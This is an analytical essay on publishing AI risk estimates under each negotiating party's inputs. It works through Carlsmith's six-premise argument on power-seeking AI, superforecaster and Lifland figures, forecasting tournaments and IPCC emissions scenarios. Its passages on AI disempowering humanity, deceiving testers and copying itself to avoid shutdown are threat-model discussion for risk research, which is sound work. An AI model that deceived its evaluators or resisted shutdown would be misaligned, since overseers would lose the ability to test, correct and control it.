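# Reporting AI risk results under every negotiating party's preferred inputs

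## Reporting a risk result under each party's assumptions

A risk model estimates how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Nuclear engineers and insurers have used such models for decades. Researchers now build them for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for cases where someone uses an AI system to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or where people lose control of a system. Governments negotiating limits on AI need such estimates because the size of the risk affects how strict the limits should be. But they can agree on a model and still disagree about the numbers to put into it. One safeguard is to run the model on every government's numbers and publish all the results together. This might expose numbers that a government chose because they suit it, but it might also make those numbers seem more credible.

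### Inputs and model structure

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into two connected tasks. Scenario building describes the chain of events from a hazard (a source of danger, such as an AI system that can write malicious code) to a harm (such as a hospital network that stops working). Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to the links of that chain.

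For cyberattacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors. With a single number for each, the calculation is a multiplication:

*expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

In practice they put a range on each factor and run the calculation many times on random draws from those ranges, but the logic is the same. The *model structure* is the steps and formulas that turn inputs into a result, here the multiplication. An *input* is a number or assumption put into the model, here each of the four factors. A party's *input set* is the full list of inputs it states as its own.

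Parties that use the same model structure can get very different results because differences between their inputs compound. Suppose an attack must pass five steps. One state estimates a 50% chance of passing each step, and another estimates 80%. Neither estimate seems unreasonable next to the other, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 3% for the first state and 33% for the second.

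That sum also makes a structural assumption, that the steps are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independence and that modelers can rarely justify it. An AI system that helps with writing malware probably helps with evading detection too. A comparison that varies only the inputs will never reveal this problem, because every party's result contains the same mistake. Finding it requires an *ensemble*, a collection of results on one question from several different models, a familiar tool in climate science.

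### One model run on every input set

The safeguard has four steps. First, the parties agree on the model structure and on what each input means, including its year and unit. Each party then states its input set, preferably with reasons. An operator runs the same model on every set. Finally, the operator publishes the results side by side, each with the inputs that produced it.

Two additions make the table more useful. A *common reference set* is a set of inputs prepared by a body that represents no single party. The operator runs it alongside the parties' own sets. A *swap test* reruns the model with one input taken from another party's set and all others unchanged. The table below shows both for two imaginary states, with invented figures.

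| Input | State A | State B | Common reference set | A's result with B's figure | B's result with A's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 200 | 100 | $80 million | $2.5 billion |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 10 | 5 | $50 million | $4 billion |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% | 4% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $50 million | $10 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
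| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$10 billion** | **$200 million** | | |

The two states never differ by more than a factor of ten on any input, and their results differ by a factor of 500.

Now suppose the parties agree not to exceed a risk of $150 million a year, which is their *tolerable level*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether an AI model crosses them. This level is specific, but the evaluators use different inputs, so State A finds the risk tolerable and State B does not. When one input is swapped at a time, State A's result exceeds the level only with State B's figure for damage, while State B's result stays above the level whichever input is swapped. This doesn't show that State B has the better numbers, because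 the level is only 7.5 times State A's result, whereas State B's result is about 67 times the level, so a single swap can more easily push State A's result above it.

Some inputs describe the future, such as how fast AI systems improve or how quickly defenders adopt them, and a party can't sensibly set each one independently of the others. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, describes a scenario as a plausible account of how the future might develop, based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions. A *scenario family* is a group of scenarios that share a storyline. Parties that choose among families have less freedom to combine whichever assumptions suit them, though they may then disagree about which storylines to include.

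Full publication may also be impossible for AI. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favored releasing general findings widely but sharing detailed scenarios and parameter values only with trusted technical bodies, partly because the details could help attackers. Negotiators might then see the whole table while the public sees only the bottom row. This would weaken the safeguard for the public, since it depends on readers seeing the inputs.

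### Why a state might choose an input for its result

A *strategic input* is one that a party chooses for the result it gives, not because the party believes it. In AI talks, a state with leading developers may prefer a low risk result, which supports light rules, while a state that trails may prefer a high one, which supports limits on the leader. Jackson and colleagues expect strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of frontier systems as low. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects pressure from both sides over the conditions for relaxing such an agreement. Companies with a stake in AI would work to satisfy the conditions regardless of their purpose, and other actors might spend resources to keep the limits in place even after safe development had become possible.

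A wide gap between two sets of inputs is weak evidence of bad faith, because sincere parties will disagree too. Finke points out that states may weigh mass unemployment against the danger from rogue AI differently from an expert council, or may be more cautious than the council.

Parties have a lot of room to choose contested AI inputs strategically because there is so little to check them against. Flood modelers can compare their estimates with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that AI risk modelers have no such records, since the catastrophes in question have not happened, and that even in cybersecurity the data are poor. Modelers therefore rely on expert judgment. For example, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They drew the baseline without AI from threat intelligence,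 past cases and expert review. To estimate how much AI adds, they surveyed nine cybersecurity experts in a Delphi study, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates. A state that disliked the answers could convene nine other experts. Their estimates would not need to be outlandish, because halving each of the four inputs in the formula above cuts the result to a sixteenth.

The effect of a strategic input also depends on the *decision rule*, which turns differing results into one decision. If the two states in the table settle on the midpoint of their results, they get about $5 billion. State B can raise that by another $5 billion by doubling its damage figure, while State A can lower it by only $5 million by halving its own. Under a worst-case rule, State B's result alone determines the outcome. If the rule is the median of all three columns, the outcome is $200 million, and State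 B gains nothing by raising its figure. Parties that know the rule in advance can choose inputs to fit it, but if the rule is left open until the results are out, they can argue for whichever one suits them.

### What readers can learn from the table

It is easiest to show that a result depends on a certain input, because a swap test does this by arithmetic and doesn't require the parties to trust each other's motives. Swap tests are a kind of sensitivity analysis. Research on Research Institute's *Illuminating neglected uncertainties* argues that analysts should make sensitivity analysis a main way of communicating findings instead of burying it in technical appendices. If a test shows that large changes in an input barely move the result, the parties can leave that input unsettled. They may also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the size of the risk. In the model above, a defense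 that halves the chance of success halves the damage under every input set, so all parties would rank it above one that cuts the chance by a tenth.

Showing a contradiction takes more work, and the table is only the starting point. A party's inputs may contradict each other, as when a state assumes that AI greatly improves malware but doesn't help with evasion at all, without explaining the difference. They may also contradict evidence, such as the uplift studies that AI developers and evaluators already run to measure how much better novices perform a task with an AI system than without one. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such measurements with the corresponding estimates in a risk model. Finally, an input may contradict what the same state has said elsewhere, for instance if its defense ministry justifies a budget with a far higher chance of successful attack than its negotiators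 state. Here a critic would first have to establish that both figures estimate the same thing. Ministries define terms differently, and they also disagree with each other.

Even a clear contradiction doesn't show why the party chose the figure. Public works are a useful comparison because researchers know how the projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, considers three explanations for wrong forecasts: technical error, optimism that planners don't notice in themselves, and deliberate misrepresentation to win approval. He rejects the first because technical errors should fall on both sides of the true value and shrink with experience. In his data on 258 transport projects, nine out of ten ran over budget, and cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. But self-deception and lying would both skew the errors in one direction, so the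 skew alone can't show which caused it. Flyvbjerg's wider argument also remains contested; TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports that the infrastructure professor Peter Love is still unpersuaded by it.

AI negotiators would have only a handful of parties to study and no outcomes to compare the estimates with. They might still find circumstantial evidence of strategy. A state's inputs might all favor its interests, or its figures might change without new evidence after the parties adopt a new decision rule. Neither sign is conclusive, because a state that thinks AI is safe will tend to give low figures throughout, and a careful analyst may revise an input because the first result looked wrong. Unless an instruction to negotiators leaks, motive will probably have to be inferred.

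### Exposure or standing

There is a case for publishing the result under each party's assumptions even if no one can prove why a party chose its inputs. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) draws on his experience on scientific advisory committees to argue that experts should present several reasonable interpretations, each with the assumptions and values behind it. He concedes that such advice is "not immune" to political manipulation, but thinks that it makes the pressure easier to see and that a single definitive answer is more vulnerable. By the same argument, parties to AI talks will bring strategic inputs however the results are reported. If they haggle over one agreed number in private, outsiders can't tell which party pushed it up or down. Outsiders can see from a table which party chose each figure and ask that party to defend it.

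The objection is that an input may gain standing merely by being printed beside the others, because equal columns suggest equal support. A state can cite its own figure as part of an official international assessment, and a figure that once looked extreme becomes one end of a recognized range. Sarewitz (2004) gives the objection a theoretical basis in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*. He argues that science can supply each side of a controversy with its own legitimate facts, which fit its interests and values, so more research may deepen the dispute. In his view, the parties have to work out their conflict of values politically before science can help.

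Stirling's review of 63 studies on the health and environmental costs of energy technologies supports both arguments. The studies' results spanned many orders of magnitude, and he writes that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies, "justifying almost any policy decision as science based". He argues that policymakers should therefore see the whole spread, which individual reports commonly hide. A critic could answer that once the spread is official, every government can use it to justify the policy it already prefers. Negotiators could give each input set a *plausibility rating*, an agreed grade for how seriously readers should take it. That would address the complaint about equal columns, but the parties would have to agree on the grades, and a state that chose its input strategically would have good reason to fight a low one.

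These are claims about how people behave, so observation can support or undermine them. If publication exposes strategic inputs, we would expect parties to withdraw or revise figures that conflict with the evidence, and ministers and journalists to quote results together with the assumptions behind them. If publication instead gives those inputs standing, we would expect parties to quote their own results without the inputs, keep extreme figures after critics have refuted them, and perhaps submit more extreme ones to stretch the range. We would also expect figures that nobody took seriously before publication to start appearing in official documents.

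A narrower range would not by itself show that publication had worked, because states can also trade concessions on numbers as they do on tariffs. Comparing how much each input moved would be more informative. Exposure should mainly change the figures that swap tests show to be decisive and that the evidence contradicts, whereas simple bargaining should bring figures closer together whether or not anyone has found fault with them.

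## Two camps' inputs in one AI risk argument

States A and B are imaginary, but real forecasters with opposed views have put their own numbers into a shared argument about AI. The argument is that people will build AI systems that seek power no one meant them to have, and will then lose control of them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits this argument into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a panel of superforecasters for their own probabilities on the same premises. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political questions that resolve within two years.

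None of these people was bargaining over a treaty, and nothing suggests that any of them gave a number they didn't believe. The comparison can therefore show whether side-by-side inputs help readers find the source of a disagreement, but not whether they expose a number chosen for bargaining advantage. The comparison is also historical, because its figures date from 2021 and 2023, before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

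### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith looks at the period up to 2070, and each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

*Timelines* is the premise that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to cover what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith gives this premise 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress. *Incentives* is the premise that people will have strong reasons to build these systems. He gives it 80%, and the other 20% mostly covers the chance that collections of specialized tools do the work instead.

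The *alignment difficulty* premise is that it will be much harder to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it meets in use than to build one that does but still looks attractive enough to release. Carlsmith gives this premise 40%. He expects complete safety to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would catch many faults unless the system deceives its testers.

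*High-impact failures* means that some of these systems, once in use, seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the probability at 65%. His main reason for doubt is that smaller accidents would probably come first and prompt a response. But he expects developers to vary widely in caution, and he is pessimistic about international coordination.

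*Disempowerment* is the premise that these failures grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He gives it 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from that outcome and governments might respond with recalls, bans or treaties. *Catastrophe* is the premise that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. He gives it 95% and admits he hasn't thought about it very much.

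The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. So one sincere analyst could defend inputs whose results differ by a factor of about 40.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note in the report gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell from it which ones he changed.

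### A swap test with logarithms

Good Judgment had twenty-one superforecasters review the argument. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith then worked, paid for the project. The reviewers first made estimates alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added forecasts. The panel's input for each premise is the median of the reviewers' final forecasts, made in May 2023.

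| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of the gap | Superforecasters' product with Carlsmith's figure | Carlsmith's product with superforecasters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% | 0.17% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% | 0.19% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% | 0.14% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% | 0.54% | 2.0% |
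| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% | 1.7% | 0.64% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% | 0.50% | 2.2% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.21%** | **100%** | | |

The two products differ by a factor of about 25. Measuring each swap in percentage points would give a confusing account of where that factor comes from. Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment adds 1.5 points to the panel's product, while the panel's figure takes 4.5 points off his. But both swaps change the product by the same factor, which is 40% divided by 5%, or eight. The whole gap is six such factors multiplied together, in the order of the table:

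*25 ≈ 0.81 × 0.89 × 0.69 × 2.6 × 8 × 2.4*

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the whole gap, and the shares add up to 100%. For disempowerment, the share is 2.08 divided by 3.20, or 65%. A negative share means that the superforecasters gave that premise the higher probability, so it narrows the gap. The shares are the same whichever input set one starts from, but only because the model just multiplies its inputs. A model that also adds terms would need a different method.

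The superforecasters' total risk estimate was lower than Carlsmith's, but they gave higher probabilities to the premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. The product of those three probabilities is 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying in the probability of high-impact failures brings the products fairly close, to 10% and 14%. The large difference comes from the disempowerment premise, which lowers them to 0.5% and 5.4%.

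Replacing only the panel's disempowerment figure with his raises the panel's product to about 1.7%. Using his figure for high-impact failures as well raises it to 4.3%, close to his own total. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether people would prevent very costly failures and contain any that happened. The two sides could have argued about when powerful AI will arrive, or whether it will be hard to align, without bringing their totals any closer.

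Other reviewers estimated a higher risk than Carlsmith did. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95%, for a product of 30%. Disempowerment accounts for 39% of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, and alignment difficulty for 36%. Lifland's product is about 144 times the superforecasters', and disempowerment accounts for 56% of that gap, while alignment difficulty contributes little. Disempowerment is the largest contributor in all three comparisons. A table with many parties would still need a swap test for each pair, because there may be no single input that explains every disagreement.

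The premises are also less separable than the shares imply. The panel thought trillion-dollar failures unlikely, perhaps because it expected people to notice smaller failures and respond. If the large failures happened anyway, that expectation would have been wrong, and a forecaster ought to become more worried about disempowerment too. Carlsmith warns that people find this kind of adjustment hard. If some superforecasters didn't adjust fully, part of the apparent disagreement about disempowerment comes from how they handled the earlier premises.

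### Problems that the inputs alone don't reveal

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that all six premises were true, the aggregate was 1%, nearly five times the product of their inputs. Carlsmith's 5% is five times this direct estimate and about 25 times the product.

One possible reason is the use of medians. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives 10% and 100%, another gives 100% and 10%, and the last gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But two of the three forecasters have a total of 10%, so the median total is 10%. A government would have the same problem if it took each input from a different ministry, because the set might represent no one's view. Asking each party to state a total as well as its inputs would at least reveal the inconsistency.

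Definitions were also a problem, because a swap test assumes that both parties' figures are estimates of the same thing. The panel gave a probability of 80% for AI systems of Carlsmith's kind by 2070, but only 40% for artificial general intelligence by the same year. The two definitions differ, though it isn't obvious that they differ enough to halve the probability. One superforecaster gave two sets of figures because "strategic awareness", part of Carlsmith's definition, could mean two things.

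Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the argument, raises a deeper objection to the chain itself. He thinks that splitting a risk into many premises lowers the estimate, because people avoid very high probabilities, which feel overconfident, and the effect compounds. A forecaster who believes that each of six premises is 99% likely should get a total of 94%, but if she writes 90% for each, she gets 53%. Soares also thinks it is more natural to ask how many separate ways things could go wrong.

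Lifland makes a related point with board games, in which a good player looks for positions that make victory nearly certain. The equivalent for AI would be a world in which no one releases a system that could disempower humanity. Forecasters who ask whether we will reach that world have to think about every developer. Lifland thinks forecasters who instead work through Carlsmith's premises tend to picture a single system or group of systems, and so underestimate the risk.

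Carlsmith accepts that such biases are possible. He adds that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, which makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound. But he points out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't put much weight on the result, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

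A long chain probably biases some parties' products more than others'. Reluctance to write 99% would lower the results of the most worried, since it affects only people who would otherwise write it, and reluctance to write 0.1% would raise the results of the least worried. A structure that both sides have accepted can therefore move one side's result more than the other's, and the parties would need a second structure, such as Lifland's, to check for this. If the chain instead lowered every party's product by the same factor, the gap and the shares in the table would stay the same, but every total would look too low beside an agreed tolerable level.

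Unlike the other premises, the catastrophe premise depends partly on values. Two people could agree exactly on what AI systems would do after taking power and still disagree about how bad that would be. Carlsmith mentions some grounds for optimism, such as that the systems might be conscious and lead good lives, but he doesn't find them reassuring enough to go below 95%. The panel's figure was 40%. Without this premise, the two products differ by a factor of 10 instead of 25. Negotiators would do well to report such an input separately, because no experiment could show that a party had stated its values wrongly.

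### Eight weeks of argument

Once a swap test has located a disagreement, the parties might try to settle it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such an attempt from April and May 2023. The researchers used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which explores the limits of the method.

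The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 researchers concerned about AI for its project. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith does, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls in which each had to summarize an opponent's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

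The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed their change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could state the other's main arguments much as the other group would have. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. He still saw value in publishing the estimates, because people in policy debates could then say how far they depart from a known starting point. A common reference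 set could serve the same purpose.

The most useful lesson for a treaty may be that sincere people can stick to their numbers through weeks of good criticism. If a state stuck to its inputs after publication, that alone would be poor evidence that it had chosen them strategically.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the institute picked the skeptics partly for their skepticism. Their continued skepticism is therefore weaker evidence about the strength of the concerned group's case than it would be if the institute had picked superforecasters at random. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied that the outcome was still informative because closer study could have exposed holes in the skeptics' early thinking and raised their estimates.

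### The search for a decisive input

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas, and the organizers collected forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what success might have looked like with two invented forecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about growth, and most of it would disappear by 2030. The project found no question that would resolve nearly as much disagreement. Its best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, an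 organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

The reason is partly arithmetic. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

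*P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)*

The METR finding would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A skeptic with those estimates can't give the finding more than a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median skeptic gave it a 1% chance, while the concerned median was 25%.

The forecasts also show that a table of inputs can mislead unless someone tests how each input affects the result. The median probability that the government would require testing of AI models before release was 80% in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. In a table of inputs, this would look like one of the sharpest disputes. Yet the answer made no difference to either group's median estimate of catastrophe, which stayed at 21% for the concerned and 0.1% for the skeptics. Several other popular topics, including AI's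 effect on economic growth before 2030, mattered just as little to the median member of each group.

The questions that did matter often mattered to only one camp. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if highly respected alignment researchers changed their minds about the risk, but this would leave the skeptics' median at 0.1%. Skeptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were probably treating their peers' views as a sign of new evidence, not merely following the group. Still, an outside critic would have difficulty persuading a state that revised its inputs only when its own experts revised theirs.

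The two groups were much closer over longer periods. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the skeptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. These results fit the swap test, which also found that the camps disagreed less about the arrival of powerful AI than about what would follow. However, superforecasters dominated the less worried side in both cases.

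The choice of question can make the same two camps look far apart or nearly agreed. Their final estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of more than 150, while their thousand-year estimates differ by a third. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a similar problem with the definition of catastrophe, which he thought covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he had in mind. He expected that AI systems might take control while the economy grew and many people survived. Negotiators who agree on a model also have to agree on the year and outcome it estimates, because a party can gain more from the choice of either than from any single input.

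### How the short-term forecasts fared

Most of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, but some forecasts from the tournament from which the skeptics were recruited have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

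Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, although the result above might seem to favor the more worried camp. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts' forecasts for the cost of clean hydrogen were further off. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between a participant's short-term accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk.

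The table of premises suggests why faster AI progress need not settle the dispute. It bears mainly on timelines, where the Good Judgment panel was already more confident than Carlsmith. If the panel had been certain about timelines, its product would have risen only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Certainty about incentives and alignment difficulty as well would have brought it to 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's total. Benchmark results provide little evidence about whether people could contain a trillion-dollar failure. A party that wanted to move the total could move it most by changing its estimate for that premise, which is also one of the hardest for anyone else to check.

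## Climate emissions scenarios, from the 2000 families to the 2026 revision

Climate negotiators have for decades faced a problem like that of the AI forecasters. They need estimates of how much greenhouse gas people will emit this century, which nobody can check in advance. Since 2000 the IPCC has used sets of emissions scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In 2026 researchers dropped the most extreme scenario, and the president of the United States cited the change as proof that climate science had been wrong.

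### Four families and forty scenarios

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* appeared in 2000. Six modeling teams produced its 40 scenarios, which run to 2100 and belong to four families. In the A1 family, economies grow very fast, new technology spreads quickly and poor regions catch up with rich ones, while world population peaks in mid-century. In A2, regions are self-reliant, population keeps rising and technology changes more slowly. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy shifts toward services and clean technology. B2 relies on local solutions and has moderate growth. No scenario includes new climate policy.

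The report describes all 40 scenarios as equally valid and gives them no probabilities. The IPCC also said that none was a central or "best-guess" scenario, and advised using more than one family in most analyses.

The A1 family is close to a swap test. Its three groups differ in energy technology (mainly fossil, mainly non-fossil or a balance of the two) but share the other driving forces. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, place the fossil-intensive group's emissions in 2100 among the highest and the non-fossil group's among the lowest. Two governments could therefore agree on population and growth and still expect very different emissions.

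The IPCC warned users against swapping single inputs between scenario families. The population of one scenario may not fit the economy of another, for instance because birth rates tend to fall as incomes rise. This limits swap tests, because parties that want consistent inputs may have to exchange a whole storyline, and then they can't tell which part of it changed the result.

Analysts wrote these scenarios, and governments approved the summary of the report. One stated aim was to inform emissions negotiations, but no government submitted a scenario as its own, so readers couldn't see which government believed which storyline. This weakens the precedent, which can show how people use a range of results but not whether a state will defend a column of results that carries its name.

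### The dispute over catching up

Analysts can also choose an input for reasons other than believing it. An evaluation of the IPCC's earlier scenarios concluded that new ones should include a large narrowing of the income gap between rich and poor countries. Schenk and Lensink found no scientific argument for this in the evaluation and suspect the aim was to avoid being unfair to developing countries. Some of the scenarios have incomes per person growing by more than 3% a year for a century. Japan managed 8% between 1950 and 1973, but according to Schenk and Lensink, no country had sustained more than 3% for even half a century.

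Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, criticized the growth figures for assuming that the income gap between rich and poor countries would close, and for measuring that gap at market exchange rates. Market rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a dollar buys more there. If a country's income per person is $1,000 at market rates and $4,000 when adjusted for purchasing power, reaching $40,000 in a hundred years requires growth of 3.8% a year on the first measure but only 2.3% on the second.

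Members of the scenario team replied that they expected prices in poor countries to approach those in rich ones as incomes did. Schenk and Lensink note that the 2000 report didn't document this method, which was described only years later. The critique also weakens the growth figures more than the emissions figures. If the country in the example ends up with the same income and the same emissions per dollar on both measures, it emits the same amount. The modeler who starts from the market rate has to assume that emissions per dollar fall faster.

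Because the team had published its numbers, two outsiders could find a questionable input and press the team to defend it. But the team had not published all of its reasoning, so readers had trouble telling a defensible convention from a mistake. Schenk and Lensink went further and argued that the B1 storyline flattered left-wing parties in Western Europe by linking sustainability with a strong welfare system. Their reviewers told them they had misunderstood the report.

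### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, argued in 2001 that if experts didn't say how likely the scenarios were, users would supply their own odds. Calling the scenarios "equally valid" doesn't settle those odds, because they depend on whether the user gives equal weight to families or to groups. The fossil-intensive group gets about 8%, a third of A1's share, if each of the four families gets 25%, but 17% if the six groups that the IPCC listed are weighted equally.

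Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, which can't be assigned probabilities the way physical quantities can. People may also change course because of the forecast. The reply has some merit, but the forecasters in the previous section gave probabilities for choices of this kind, such as whether governments would contain a dangerous AI system. Their totals differed by a factor of 25. Their example suggests that climate experts could also have given probabilities but might not have agreed on them.

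To avoid the dispute, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, accepted that probabilities work well for some problems but recommended a different approach for climate policy. Analysts start from the available policies, test each in many scenarios and look for one that performs reasonably well in most of them. They then describe the cases in which that policy fails and work out how likely those cases would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

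Suppose a sea wall costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of damage if the sea rises quickly. It is worth building if the chance of a quick rise is above 10%. Council members who put that chance at 20% and 60% can both vote for the wall without settling who is right. If another member puts it at 3%, the council knows it needs to discuss whether the chance is above 10%.

Lempert and colleagues admit that analysts still have to choose the models, the scenarios and the policies to test. Negotiators could make these choices strategically. A state that dislikes a policy could insist on a scenario in which the policy fails, and if no one may grade the scenarios, the other states have no agreed reason to give that one less attention.

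Schneider was right that people would pick favorites among the scenarios. Schenk and Lensink found that a few of the scenarios' own authors were already calling B2 "dynamics-as-usual" in 2000, the year before he made his argument. In 2004 another writer picked the fossil-intensive version of A1 as "business as usual".

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

For the IPCC's next generation of scenarios, researchers reversed the order of work. The climate modeler Gavin Schmidt explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that they first picked a few pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations that spanned the published literature, so that climate modelers could start at once. They left the matching social and economic storylines for later. The highest pathway was RCP8.5 (Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5), named for the extra heating from greenhouse gases in 2100, 8.5 watts per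 square meter of the Earth's surface.

The name therefore describes a result and not the inputs behind it. Schmidt says the reasons behind a pathway are secondary for climate modelers, since a climate model responds to gases however they got into the air. Those reasons mattered more to someone who used RCP8.5 to plan a bridge or price a loan. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that carbon dioxide emissions triple in this scenario by 2100, coal use grows fivefold, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

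RCP8.5's designers chose it to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. The percentile is its rank among those scenarios, and modelers publish scenarios for many reasons besides thinking them likely, so it doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of coming true. The IPCC had warned in 2000 that the spread of its own scenarios did not represent their likelihood.

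Many people nonetheless presented RCP8.5 as the most likely future without climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modelers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Critics have tried to measure the problem by counting papers. In a comment on Schmidt's post, the writer Thomas Fuller wrote that thousands of papers had used RCP8.5 as a base case. Schmidt objects to counting papers that merely mention it, because many studies have good reasons to use a very high scenario.

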